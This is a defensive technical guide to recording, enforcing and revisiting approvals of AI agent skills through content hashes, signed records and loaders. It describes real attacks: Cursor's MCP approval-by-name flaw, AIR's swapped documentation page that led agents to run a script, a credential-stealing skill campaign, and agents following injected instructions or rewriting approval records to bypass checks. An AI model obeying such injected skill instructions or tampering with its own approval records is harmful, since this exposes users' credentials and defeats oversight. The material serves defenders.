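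For a single skill, a manifest is usually the best choice. Even with 50 files, it is only a few kilobytes, so a tree would save almost no space. None of the three shows which lines changed within a file, so the auditor needs a copy of the approved version to see that.

A tree becomes more useful for a large library of skills, where each skill's content hash can be one entry and the top hash identifies the whole set. This helps with scans for dangerous combinations of skills. If the agent adds or edits any skill, the top hash changes, so the software can detect that the combination scan is out of date even though the other skills' approvals still match their files.

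## Recording an approval and enforcing it when a skill loads

A content hash identifies one version of the deploy-staging skill, but it does not show whether anyone approved that version or what they knew about it. The approval record stores that information with the hash. The agent's software checks the record before loading the skill, and an auditor can read it after something goes wrong.

### What the record should contain

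If deploy-staging turns out to contain a harmful step, an auditor will want to know where the step came from, why the scan did not stop it and who allowed it. Each field in the record helps answer one of these questions.

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Content hash | Which exact files does this decision cover? |
| Previous hash | Which version did this one replace? |
| Author model and session | Which model wrote the change, and during what work? |
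| Sources | Which web pages, files or logs did the model write from? |
| Scanner and rule version | Could a newer scanner find something that this one missed? |
| Findings | Which problems did the approver know about? |
| Files not scanned | Which parts of the skill did the scanner skip? |
| Approver | Which person or policy made the decision? |
| Time | Did the decision come before or after a known incident? |
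| Decision and reason | Did the approver allow this version, and why? |

Standard records for other software cover only part of this list. SPDX and CycloneDX, two common formats, list the components inside a program, so that a company can find every product with a faulty part. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) points out that these component lists do not show which session introduced a change, which model wrote it or whether a person reviewed it. The in-toto format is more flexible. It holds signed statements about software, each with a subject, a type of claim and the claim itself, so it could carry an approval record.

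The scanner's name and version may not be enough to interpret an old result, because an operator can change the rules without installing a new version. *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (2026) proposes storing a hash of the rules as well, along with a signed statement that lists the hashes of the evidence files. An approval record can likewise store only the hash of a long scan report, with the report itself kept elsewhere. If a language model took part in the review, its full reply is worth keeping, since a second run may give a different verdict.

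A web address is a weak record of a source because the page can change or disappear. A saved copy with its own hash lets the auditor see what the author model read.

The software itself should fill in the approver and the decision. OpenClaw's "apply" parameter was flawed because the agent could set the value that determined whether its work needed approval. An approval record has the same weakness if the model that wrote the skill can enter the approver's name.

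### A sample record for deploy-staging

Suppose a reviewer refuses the first draft because of the unseen installer. The author model rewrites step 2 so that the agent asks the user to install the missing tool, and narrows the allowed-tools field to the test command and deploy.sh. The reviewer approves this second version. In the record below, the words in angle brackets stand for full hashes and identifiers.

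```
skill:          deploy-staging
content_hash:   sha256:<second version>
previous_hash:  sha256:<refused first draft>
author_model:   <model name and version>
session:        <session ID>, from a /learn request
sources:        session transcript, sha256:<transcript>
                web page with the installation command,
                saved copy sha256:<page>
scanner:        SkillSpector 2.9.5, fixed rules only
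rules_hash:     sha256:<rules>
scan_report:    sha256:<full report>
findings:       1 high: scripts/deploy.sh reads an access key
not_scanned:    no files skipped; Python checks did not
                apply to scripts/deploy.sh
decision:       approved
reason:         the key works only on the staging server
approver:       <user account>
time:           2026-12-05 14:20 UTC
```

The refused draft also needs a record, so that the auditor can use the previous hash to find it and compare the two versions. The reason field shows that the approver saw the high-severity finding and accepted it, which the word "approved" alone would not show.

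### What Hermes records

According to Nous Research, Hermes uses a file called lock.json to record skills that users install from a marketplace or repository. The file holds the source address, content hash, scanner version, findings, time, and whether the scan result was new or cached.

Hermes keeps a different record for skills that the agent writes. According to *Curator*, Nous Research's manual page on maintaining these skills, Hermes adds an entry to a ledger whenever the agent, the background review or a user's command changes a skill. The table compares the fields that Nous Research lists for each kind of record.

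| | Installed skill (lock.json) | Skill written by the agent (ledger) |
|---|---|---|
| Content hash | One for the whole skill | One for each file, before and after the change |
| Origin | Source address | Type of actor, and the session if available |
| Scanner version and findings | Yes | Not listed |
| New or cached scan | Yes | Not listed |
| Approver and decision | Not listed | Not listed |

For deploy-staging, the ledger could show that the agent created both files during a certain session, but not that a scanner had examined them or that a person had approved them, even if the user had turned on both safeguards.

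The ledger is mainly for seeing and undoing changes. It stores each file's old contents as well as the hash, so a user can reverse one change without touching the rest of the library. Nous Research calls it "telemetry, never a gate". If Hermes fails to write an entry, the change to the skill still goes through, and users can turn the ledger off. An approval system must instead refuse to load a skill that has no record.

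Hermes also stores a field called created_by for each skill, which controls whether automatic maintenance may archive the skill. Nous Research warns against reading the field as a record of authorship, and a user can change it with a command. A skill made with /learn gets the value "learn", and one from the background review gets "agent".

The background review can also edit a skill that the user installed from elsewhere. The findings in lock.json then describe the installed version, while the agent uses the edited one. Hermes detects that the hashes differ, but it uses this to keep the next update from overwriting the edits, and the skill stays in use. A hash comparison enforces an approval only if the software refuses to load a skill whose hash doesn't match.

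### Approval by name and approval by content

Software can also store the right facts but look them up the wrong way. If it looks up approvals by the skill's name, every later edit to the skill inherits the first approval. A flaw in Cursor, an AI code editor, illustrates this risk.

A Cursor project can include a configuration file for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI models to other software. Each entry has a name, a command that starts the tool and the command's arguments. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time it appeared. In July 2025, researchers at the security company Check Point found that Cursor tied this approval to the entry's name alone. *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes how an attacker could add a harmless command to a shared project, wait for a colleague to approve it and then replace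 the command. Cursor would then run the new command every time the colleague opened the project, without asking for approval again.

The public vulnerability database GCVE (2025) lists versions up to 1.2.4 as affected. An attacker needed permission to change a branch of the project that the victim used, or a way to write files on the victim's machine. GitHub, which issued the vulnerability record, scored the flaw at 7.2 out of 10, and the US National Vulnerability Database scored it at 8.8. The scores differ only on whether the access the attacker needed counts as high or low privilege. In early August 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA recorded no known exploitation.

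Check Point reported the flaw on July 16, and Cursor released version 1.3 on July 29. The release notes did not mention the flaw, but Charikov and colleagues tested the new version and found that any change to an entry, even an added space, now triggers the approval prompt again.

Approval by name would be riskier still for skills that agents write, because agents edit them routinely. A user might approve a harmless deploy-staging skill in March, and by June the agent could have rewritten it five times. Approval by hash covers only the March version. Each rewrite has a new, unapproved hash, so the software has to ask the user again or apply its policy to the new files.

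Some products combine the two methods. AI Security Gateway's *AI Skill Security Hub* describes a central registry where agents submit their skills for scanning and an administrator approves them. The registry stores a SHA-256 hash, the reviewer's name and optional notes. When an agent submits changed source code, the skill returns to "pending", even if the administrator approved an earlier version.

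However, the registry has one entry per name and version number, and agents look skills up by name. If deploy-staging changes and the agent does not resubmit it, a query for the name still returns "approved". The hub also relies on prompt instructions telling the agent to submit changed skills and not to use unapproved ones. An agent that follows an injected instruction may do neither. A loader that computes the hash without going through the model would close both gaps.

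When approval is tied to a skill's exact content, correcting a spelling mistake cancels it just as adding a malicious payload does. As a partial remedy, *The Decomposition Is the Fingerprint* (2026) proposes giving each component of a skill a fingerprint that stays similar when the text changes slightly. A match helps a reviewer find the approved version that a rewritten skill came from and read only the differences. The paper states that a similar fingerprint cannot certify that a component is unchanged, which still requires an exact hash. A fingerprint match should therefore not carry an approval over to new text.

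A loader may also accept an old version of a skill that the reviewer has since replaced. Suppose the reviewer approves deploy-staging, later finds that step 4 restores the wrong release, and approves a corrected version. If someone brings back the faulty version, a loader that only checks whether a hash appears among past approvals will accept it, because the first approval is still valid. Metere (2026), in *Skills as Verifiable Artifacts*, addresses this by giving each signed skill a version number that can only go up. The software rejects an older version once it has encountered a newer one. An approval record can also block old versions by marking earlier approvals as withdrawn, but a user who deliberately goes back to an old version then has to approve it again.

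### The gap between check and use

A file can change after the software checks it but before the agent uses it. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use flaw. It has long affected ordinary programs, but research on it in AI agents is recent. A July 2026 survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, found only two papers on it.

The first was by Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*. They built a benchmark of 66 realistic tasks in which an agent might check something, such as a file or a reply from a web service, and act on it after it had changed. They tried rewording the user's prompt, monitoring for changes, and fusing the checking tool with the tool that acts. Together, these measures reduced the share of runs with such a flaw from 12% to 8%. That is a modest gain, but the agents in those tasks chose their own steps. Loading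 a skill follows a fixed routine, so ordinary code can close most of the gap:

1. Copy the draft into a folder that the agent cannot change.
2. Compute the content hash of the copy.
3. Scan the copy and show the same copy to the reviewer.
4. Store the hash with the findings and the decision.
5. At loading, read each file once, hash the bytes just read, compare the result with the approved hash, and give the agent those same bytes.

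If the software scanned the draft in place and hashed it afterwards, any edit made between the two steps would receive an approval meant for the earlier text. A similar problem arises in step 5 if the loader hashes the files on disk and then reopens them to pass them to the agent, because the files can change in the short time between the two reads.

The interval between checking a file and using it is longer for scripts because agents load skills in stages. The software may check the whole folder when the agent reads SKILL.md, but the agent might not run deploy.sh until the application's tests have finished, perhaps ten minutes later. The software can check the script again just before running it, or run it from a read-only copy made when the skill loaded.

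Metere's design instead freezes the skills. It verifies all of them before the agent reads any outside input, then bars the agent from editing a loaded skill for the rest of the session. If the agent tries to edit one, a person or a preset policy decides whether to allow it, and the software logs the decision and the hashes before and after the edit, even if the edit is refused. A permitted edit creates a new skill that needs verification before the next session. This design suits a library that people maintain, but it conflicts with OpenClaw's practice of correcting a misleading step in the same turn, because the agent would have to finish the session with the faulty skill.

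A loader's checks are effective only if the agent cannot reach skills by another route. *Sealing the Audit-Runtime Gap for LLM Skills* (Shen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes SIGIL, an experimental system in which every skill must pass through one loader. The loader looks up the skill's audited record in a registry, verifies the skill against that record and applies the approved permissions before any of the skill's text reaches the model. If a skill stays on its owner's machine, the registry can store just a hash, and the loader checks the local file against it.

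In tests based on 1,079 public skills, SIGIL caught all tampering with local copies. The local hash check added at most 0.495 milliseconds, and a registry lookup took 51.7 to 157.6 milliseconds on average, depending on the type of registry. Neither delay is noticeable beside the seconds that a model takes to answer. The detection result assumes that an attacker cannot replace the loader. An agent with an unrestricted shell can also bypass any loader by reading a skill's files directly.

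### Revision hashes and cached scans

OpenClaw once had much of this built in. Its *Proposal content, support files, and the agent tool* documents the September 2026 version of its proposal system, in which each revision of a draft had its own hash. A request to evaluate, apply or reject a draft could include the hash the requester expected. If the author model had revised the draft in the meantime, the hashes differed and OpenClaw refused the request. This check kept a reviewer who had read one version of deploy-staging from approving another by accident.

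Outside tools could evaluate a draft and return "pass", "revise" or "block". OpenClaw stored each result with the exact revision evaluated. Before applying a change to an existing skill, it checked the live skill again. If any file there had changed since the evaluation, the draft needed a new evaluation. An append-only log recorded when a draft was created, revised, evaluated, applied, rejected, quarantined or found to be out of date.

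The system stopped a draft only if an evaluator finished and returned "block", so an evaluator crash did not stop the draft. OpenClaw also acknowledged that its tool permissions could not stop agents from writing skill files directly.

OpenClaw has since retired the proposal system. According to its current manual, outside software can still be notified of each change to a skill after it takes effect, but can no longer evaluate a draft beforehand. The change history that OpenClaw still keeps is weaker evidence that a particular reviewer approved a particular set of bytes.

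According to Nous Research, Hermes stores the scan result for each of a project's own skills under the skill's content hash and scans the skill again only when the hash changes. It keeps these results outside the project folder, so a hostile project cannot include its own clean result.

The key for a cache of this kind needs the scanner version and a hash of the scanner's rules as well as the content hash, so that unchanged skills are scanned again when the scanner improves. For example, if a scanner gains a rule for plain-language installer steps, it should apply that rule to deploy-staging even if the skill hasn't changed. Nous Research mentions only a change in content as the trigger for a new scan of a project skill. The new result should not silently cancel an existing approval, but a new serious finding is a good reason to ask the approver again.

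### Who could alter the record

An approval record gives little protection if the program it restrains can rewrite it. Hermes keeps both lock.json and the ledger inside its skills folder in the user's home directory. Unless the operator has set up a sandbox or separate permissions, the agent's shell commands and any skill's scripts can change those files. Someone who can edit deploy.sh could then also replace the approved hash, and the altered skill would pass the check.

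A first protection is an append-only log, where the software adds entries and never overwrites old ones. A correction appears as a new entry, so the mistake stays visible. This protects against errors in the software's normal operation, but if the log is an ordinary file, any program with write permission can still change an old line.

Chaining the entries makes such a change detectable. Each entry gets a hash that also covers the hash of the entry before it:

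*h*₁ = *H*(entry 1)
*hᵢ* = *H*(*hᵢ*₋₁, entry *i*)

If someone changes entry 3 of 100, *h*₃ no longer matches, and neither does any later value. But the calculation needs no secret, so a program that can rewrite the whole file can change entry 3 and recompute all 98 values from *h*₃ to *h*₁₀₀ in well under a second. It can also delete the newest entries, which leaves a shorter chain that is still valid. To catch either change, an auditor needs a copy of the latest hash from somewhere the program could not reach. Sending that hash to another machine every hour would let the auditor detect changes to anything older than an hour.

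To create a digital signature, the approver signs the record with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the record has not changed since. An attacker without the private key cannot forge an approval, but can still delete one or put back an older signed record. The agent must not be able to use the key either. If the agent's software signs every skill it saves, the signature shows only which software saved the file.

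Sigstore, a free signing service, lets users sign files without keeping a long-term key on their machines. The signer logs in with an existing account, receives a short-lived certificate, and signs the file, and the service then records the signature in a public log (*Cryptographic Registry Provenance*, 2026). Automated workflows can also have such accounts, so a valid signature does not prove that a person took part.

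Storing the record outside the agent's reach protects it from deletion as well as editing. It could be kept under another user account on the same machine, on a company server or in a public registry. Shen and colleagues ran SIGIL's registry on a tamper-evident database, a transparency log and two blockchains. The registry keeps the audit report, the version history, and each auditor's identity and vote. All four preserve decisions whether or not they are correct, so the registry will certify a malicious skill if enough auditors collude to approve it.

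For a single user, a separate account or a small server is probably enough, though a server moves the risk to whoever runs it. Metere explicitly assumes that no attacker has taken over the signing key, the log's storage or the enforcement software, and every design here needs some version of that assumption.

An outside inventory can help even without approvals. StepSecurity's *Agent Skills* describes a service that collects the hashes of SKILL.md files from all of a company's developer machines and highlights skills whose hashes differ, but does not determine which copy is correct. Because the service compares only SKILL.md, two copies of deploy-staging that differ only in deploy.sh would look the same. It labels a skill with no known source "Authored on device", although someone may have copied the skill there by hand. This is another reason to record the author and session when the agent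 saves the file.

### Signed skills from a publisher

NVIDIA signs the agent skills it publishes. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills* explains that each skill comes with a separate file, skill.oms.sig, in the OpenSSF Model Signing format, which NVIDIA also uses for AI models. This file lists the hash of every file in the skill and has one signature over the whole list. After downloading the folder, a user can check it with a certificate obtained from NVIDIA.

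A strict check fails if the folder contains a file that the signature does not cover. An optional setting permits such files. NVIDIA recommends strict checking for production releases, but the sample commands in its announcement of signed skills turn on the permissive setting, which would let an added script or reference file pass unnoticed. Only strict checking makes sense for an approval, because an agent can read or run any file in the folder.

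NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* puts the signature last, after the scan, a check for duplicates, a test of whether the skill improves an agent's work, and a skill card that states the skill's purpose, owner, licence and known risks. Together, these steps supply much of an approval record. The scan leaves out generated artifacts and evaluation files, but the signature covers everything in the folder, so a valid signature can cover files that the scanner never read. The record should list those files.

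NVIDIA says that signing proves only that the released skill is the one NVIDIA signed, not that the skill is safe. The company also describes its use of signatures for skills as an experiment.

A publisher's signature suits downloaded skills better than skills an agent writes. When the user's own agent improves a signed skill, the signature check correctly fails, and the publisher has no part in approving the new version. The deploy-staging skill has no publisher. It would be more useful for the person who approved the skill to sign the content hash and the rest of the record.

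### How long the evidence lasts

Agents can change skills many times a week, and products limit how much history they keep. OpenClaw keeps the ten newest versions of each skill and the 500 newest entries in each agent's change history. If an agent makes ten changes a day across all its skills, the history covers 50 days. An auditor who investigates a leaked key after three months would not find the entry that introduced the faulty step, and probably would not find the version that contained it.

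Nous Research sets a default limit of five megabytes for the Hermes ledger. When the file grows past that, Hermes compacts it and then, if necessary, drops the oldest entries. It also deletes stored file contents that no remaining entry refers to. A user can set the limit to zero to keep the ledger forever.

If a log is limited by size or number of entries, a burst of small edits pushes out older entries sooner, whether the edits come from a busy agent or from someone trying to hide something. A time limit, such as one year, avoids this but needs more space in busy periods. In a chained log, the software should also save the hash of the last entry it dropped, so that an auditor can still verify the rest of the chain.

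The log should keep the approval record for a version as long as that version is in use. At two kilobytes each, 10,000 approval records take up only 20 megabytes. Full copies of the skills need more space, so an operator may reasonably delete old ones first. The operator can then use the remaining hash to confirm that a copy from a backup is the approved version, but cannot recreate the missing files from it.

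Upgrades can also cut off access to approval history. When OpenClaw retired its proposal system, the request that had listed each draft's events began to return an error. An auditor checking in December could no longer use it to find out who had approved a skill in September. Exporting approval records to a plain format outside the product keeps them readable without a particular version of the software.

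## Changes that a matching hash does not reveal

*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* labels as "checked once, trusted forever" the mistake of verifying a skill package at installation and relying on that result for every later use. Checking the skill's hash at every load avoids this mistake, but the check covers only the skill's own folder. The skill can still behave differently because the agent combines those files with web pages, other software, permissions and a model, all of which can change while the folder stays the same.

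### Web pages and installers

A skill can direct the agent to follow instructions on a web page. The hash covers the page's address, which is in SKILL.md, but not the text at that address. The page's owner, or anyone who takes over the site, can change that text at any time.

Step 2 in the first draft of deploy-staging was worse, because the agent would run the download without reading it. If the reviewer had approved that draft, the server could have sent a safe installer in March and a malicious one in June, and the skill's content hash would have matched both times. *Security of OpenClaw Agents* (2026) explains that fetching a script at run time bypasses local verification and static inspection, because whatever arrives from the network runs as code.

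Some legitimate skills also rely on outside content. An appendix to *Agent Skills in the Wild* counts 67 skills that download and run outside scripts, and gives Google's installer for its cloud tools as an example. Li and colleagues cite the security firm AIR, which found that 17,822 of 142,836 published skills (12.5%) relied on outside instructions it considered untrustworthy.

### Software packages without a fixed version

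A script that names a software package without specifying a version usually installs the newest one. In January 2026, the security company SafeDep demonstrated that such a script can pass review and then run malicious code months later, after someone publishes a malicious version of the package. Li and colleagues stress that no reviewer could have found the problem, because the malicious code did not exist yet.

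Skills written by AI have a related weakness because language models sometimes invent plausible package names. An attacker can later register one of these names, and the next run then installs the attacker's package. A reviewer can prevent this by looking up every package before approval and treating a name that doesn't exist as an error.

The approved version of deploy-staging asks the user to install the deployment tool, so the unseen download is gone. However, the skill still uses code that the content hash does not cover. The script deploy.sh calls whichever version of the tool is on the machine, building the application may download packages, and step 1 runs the project's tests, which the user's colleagues may edit every day.

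### Other skills, permissions and the model

A newly installed skill can make deploy-staging dangerous without changing it, for example by writing files into the build folder that deploy.sh copies to the server.

Permissions can also change without affecting the hash. The reviewer accepted the use of an access key because "the key works only on the staging server". If an administrator later gives the same key access to the live server, the hash still matches, but the reason for the approval is no longer true. Turning off a sandbox has a similar effect, since deploy.sh can then reach files and network addresses that the reviewer assumed it couldn't.

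Moving a skill to another product can also change its permissions. The Cloud Security Alliance warns that a skill rated safe by a scanner on one platform may behave differently on another. Li and colleagues argue that if a product ignores the allowed-tools field, filling it in is worse than leaving it out, because it gives the user false confidence.

The model matters because most of a skill is ordinary language. In step 4 of deploy-staging, the agent restores the previous version if the site does not respond. One model might wait ten seconds before deciding that the site has not responded, and another might retry for five minutes. If the deployment tool is missing, a more independent model might install it without asking, despite the instruction in step 2.

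Models also differ in how they react to harmful text. Firmis Labs, a small security vendor, reports in *State of AI Agent Security* (2026) that only Claude Opus refused all three kinds of attack in its tests. The SKILL-INJECT experiments by Schmotz and colleagues provide better evidence. In them, obedience to plainly harmful instructions varied widely with the agent and model. A new model may well be safer than the old one, but the content hash does not show whether it is.

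### The AIR demonstration

In June 2026, AIR published a test of the linked-page problem. It placed a skill for designing web pages in a popular open-source collection and advertised it on Instagram. The skill referred agents to a documentation page that AIR controlled. The page was harmless when scanners from Cisco, NVIDIA and the marketplace skills.sh cleared the skill, according to The Hacker News (2026). AIR later changed the page so that agents ran a script that only sent the user's email address to AIR.

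Others have confirmed part of this. *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill* (Hoppe, 2026) traced the submission and its review on GitHub. In September the skill file was still public, and Hoppe found no malicious code in it. The Hacker News judges the method sound because the scanners examine only the submitted package and others have independently demonstrated the same weakness.

The scale is less certain. AIR says it reached about 26,000 agents, some of them on corporate accounts, and could have taken full control of them. The Hacker News notes that nobody has independently confirmed these claims, and that AIR was launching its own managed skill marketplace. Li and colleagues state the 26,000 figure as fact, but their source is AIR's report.

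A hash check would not have detected the attack, because AIR changed the page and not the skill's own files. Li and colleagues also conclude that the hash of those files would have stayed the same throughout.

### The skills that Zenity Labs found

Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* describes a real attack that did change the skill files. Someone copied the skills of Paperclip, a popular AI tool, and published them on skills.sh under a similar name. The copies began getting installs while they were still harmless.

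| Date (2026) | What changed | Effect on the skills' content hashes |
|---|---|---|
| July 5 | The first installs appeared, with the skill files identical to the originals | None |
| July 6 | Malicious code entered the surrounding repository | None |
| July 11 | Instructions to run a credential-stealing program entered the skill folders | Changed |
| August 2 | Vercel, which runs skills.sh, and Microsoft, which owns GitHub, removed the skills | None on installed copies |

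A loader that checked hashes would have refused the July 11 version for any user who had approved the July 5 version. The check would have had to cover the whole folder, because the harmful command was in a secondary setup document. It would not have protected anyone who first approved a skill after July 11, because the hash they approved would have been the malicious version's. Most users were probably in that position. The public install counters for these skills passed 1.7 million by August 2, while the marketplace's 24-hour list for July 11 showed only 46,600 installs across six of them.

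The July 11 instructions also downloaded the credential-stealing program from the attacker's server. The attacker could replace that program without changing the skill again, so the skill's hash would still match, as in AIR's demonstration.

Zenity Labs ran the skills in a contained environment and saw the program arrive and collect credentials. Outside researchers had already reported two malicious software packages from the same campaign, each within about two hours of its publication. An Internet Archive page from July 11 shows the skills on the marketplace's trending list. The number of victims is unknown because the counters total the installs of related skills, not the people affected. Zenity had a commercial interest in the subject. When it presented the research in August, it launched a service that tests skills by running them (Zenity, 2026).

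Security guidance now treats changes to a skill file separately from changes to the documents it links to. A draft of the *Agentic Skills Top 10*, a risk list by the non-profit security organisation OWASP, recommends fixed versions and hash verification to guard against "update drift". The list that the security company Adversa AI describes also has an entry for outside instructions, which covers cases where a linked document changes but the skill file does not.

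### Local copies and fixed dependencies

The most direct remedy for outside content is to include it in the content hash. If a skill needs a documentation page, the author can save the reviewed page in the references folder and point the agent to that copy, so the hash covers the text the agent reads.

A saved copy doesn't receive later corrections to the original. In *Skill Constellations*, Seddik (2026) reconstructed how skills spread across GitHub and found that only 20.9% of copies followed a later edit of their source. Earlier research found that copied code files received security fixes in 47% to 84% of cases. These figures are only loosely comparable, because Seddik counted all edits, many of which are unimportant. Still, they suggest that someone has to be responsible for checking the original. Seddik recommends that platforms distribute references to specific versions instead of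 copies. If such a reference includes a hash, the agent gets the approved bytes and the owner can see when a newer version exists.

An installer or package can stay outside the folder if the skill records its hash. Suppose the first draft of deploy-staging had used these commands, with the words in angle brackets standing for real values:

```
curl --fail --output installer.sh <fixed address>
echo "<approved hash>  installer.sh" | sha256sum --check \
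  && sh installer.sh
```

The first command saves the installer without running it. The second compares the installer's SHA-256 hash with the approved value and runs the file only if they match. The approved value is part of the skill, so the content hash covers it. An attacker who replaces the installer causes a mismatch, and an agent that edits the approved value changes the content hash and needs a new approval. If the installer downloads more files, those need hashes as well.

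For packages, a lockfile does the same by listing the exact version and hash of every package, including those that other packages need. Li and colleagues say this takes the author almost no effort. It takes more work later, because every update, including a security fix, requires a new lockfile and a new approval.

To reduce that work, Li and colleagues suggest asking for approval again only when a change in the skill's behaviour exceeds some threshold. Such a threshold would be hard to set. AIR's skill was dangerous because a web address belonged to AIR instead of Google, and a reviewer could easily treat a change of address as minor.

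### Restricting network access

A sandbox can limit deploy-staging's network access to the staging server and the package sources the build needs. If the deployment tool later becomes malicious, it can't send the user's other keys to an unlisted address. In the Zenity campaign, blocking unlisted sites would have stopped the credential-stealing program from reaching the attacker's server.

However, a list of permitted sites does not control what those sites send. If a reviewer had allowed AIR's documentation address because the skill appeared to need it, the changed page would still have reached the agent. Developers also need broad sites such as GitHub, where anyone can publish.

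The list of allowed addresses also needs upkeep. When a package source moves to a new address, deployments fail until someone updates the settings, and users who see many failures may turn the restriction off. A skill that needs no network access is easier to restrict because its sandbox can block all connections.

### When to check an approval again

Different changes call for different checks:

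| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| The scanner gains new rules | The scan of every approved skill |
| The agent gets a new model | Test runs, starting with skills that use credentials or delete data |
| The reviewing model changes | Its review of the higher-risk skills |
| Someone adds or edits a skill | The scan for dangerous combinations |
| A key, sandbox or permission setting changes | The comparison of requested and needed access |
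| A linked page or package changes | The review of the new content |

Fixed-rule scans are fast enough to repeat for a whole library. At about one second per skill, 200 skills take less than four minutes. A test run with SkillDetonate averages 153 seconds, so 200 of them would take about eight and a half hours and use about 2.8 million tokens. An operator could test only the riskiest skills before switching models, or keep the old model for those skills until the tests finish.

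Scanning the folder again would not have detected AIR's change, because the same rules applied to the same files give the same result. To detect it, the software has to fetch the linked page and compare it with the reviewed copy. Ordinary pages often change, so the comparison raises false alarms. A hostile server may also send the scanner a different page from the one it sends the agent. A saved copy is safer when the skill doesn't need live information.

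An expiry date covers changes that nobody noticed. After that date, the loader refuses the skill until someone renews the approval. Suppose a library has 60 skills and an outside change is equally likely on any day. If every renewal catches such a change, it lasts for half the interval on average:

| Approval lasts | Renewals per year | Average time before renewal |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 730 | 15 days |
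| 90 days | 243 | 45 days |
| 365 days | 60 | 183 days |

Shorter approval periods protect better but require far more work, and a reviewer with 14 renewals a week may stop reading them. Short periods suit skills that rely on outside content or credentials, while a skill that only formats a weekly summary can have a long one. A renewal should repeat the relevant checks, because clicking "approve" again on unchanged files adds nothing. The software should also give warning before an approval expires, because an expired approval could block an urgent deployment.

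### Withdrawing an approved hash

When a skill turns out to be unsafe, the operator can mark its content hash as withdrawn, and every loader that checks the list of withdrawn hashes will refuse the skill, even if its files never changed. The hash of AIR's skill could not reveal the new web page, but the operator could still use it to identify and block every exact copy.

The Agent Skills standard has no way to send such a withdrawal to installed copies. In the Zenity campaign, the platforms removed the skills within 12 hours of hearing about them, but TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reports that users still had to delete their own copies. A company therefore needs its own list and loaders that check it.

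If a loader can't reach the list, it can refuse all skills, which stops work during a network failure, or use its last saved copy, which may be out of date. Accepting a saved copy for up to a day is a reasonable compromise for most skills. Withdrawing a skill doesn't affect sessions that have already loaded it, so the software should stop those sessions or alert their users.

A withdrawn hash blocks only exact copies. Zenity Labs lists hashes for three versions of the malicious setup document and for several packed skills. The document hashes are more useful because a loader that checks manifests can use them to refuse every skill that contains a listed version. Zenity Labs found one version in seven locations.

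### Finding affected machines and sessions

Approval records show who allowed a skill, but not who used it. For that, the loader needs to write an entry each time an agent loads the skill, and store it where the agent can't change it. An entry for deploy-staging might look like this:

```
time:          2026-12-05 15:02 UTC
machine:       <machine ID>
session:       <session ID>
content_hash:  sha256:<second version>
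model:         <model name and version>
permissions:   sha256:<permission settings>
skill_library: sha256:<list of installed skills>
outside_files: deployment tool, sha256:<program file>
```

After someone judges a version unsafe, an investigator can proceed as follows:

1. **List the hashes.** Start with the skill's content hash and search the saved manifests for other skills that contain the same harmful file.
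2. **Find the copies.** Search every machine, shared repository and backup for those hashes. Edited copies have different hashes, so search for the harmful address or command as well.
3. **Find the sessions.** Search the load entries, which also reveal machines where someone has since deleted the skill.
4. **Establish what ran.** Compare the sessions with command and network logs. Zenity Labs advises treating a machine as compromised if the malicious program ran, and investigating other cases of installation or use. If nobody can rule out that the program ran, the owner should replace every credential it could have reached.
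5. **Check what the sessions left behind.** Inspect memory, instruction files and any skills that the agent wrote afterwards.

The last field of the load entry is useful when the fault lies outside the skill. Suppose 300 sessions used deploy-staging, and 12 of them ran while a hostile version of the deployment tool was present. The skill's content hash is the same in all 300 entries, but the tool's hash, recorded in the last field, is different in those 12, so an investigator can start with them. Without that field, the investigator would have to rely on the dates when the hostile version was available, and those may be uncertain.

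The logs must also go back far enough to cover the earliest affected sessions. The malicious Paperclip skills were available for 22 days before they were removed, so a company that kept two weeks of entries could not have found those sessions.

Step 5 matters because instructions that a skill wrote into memory can outlast the skill, as ThreatDown's *Weaponizing autonomy* warns. The agent may also have used an affected session as source material for a new skill. A search for the withdrawn skill's hash will miss the new skill, which has its own hash, but the investigator can find it through the session and source fields in its approval record.
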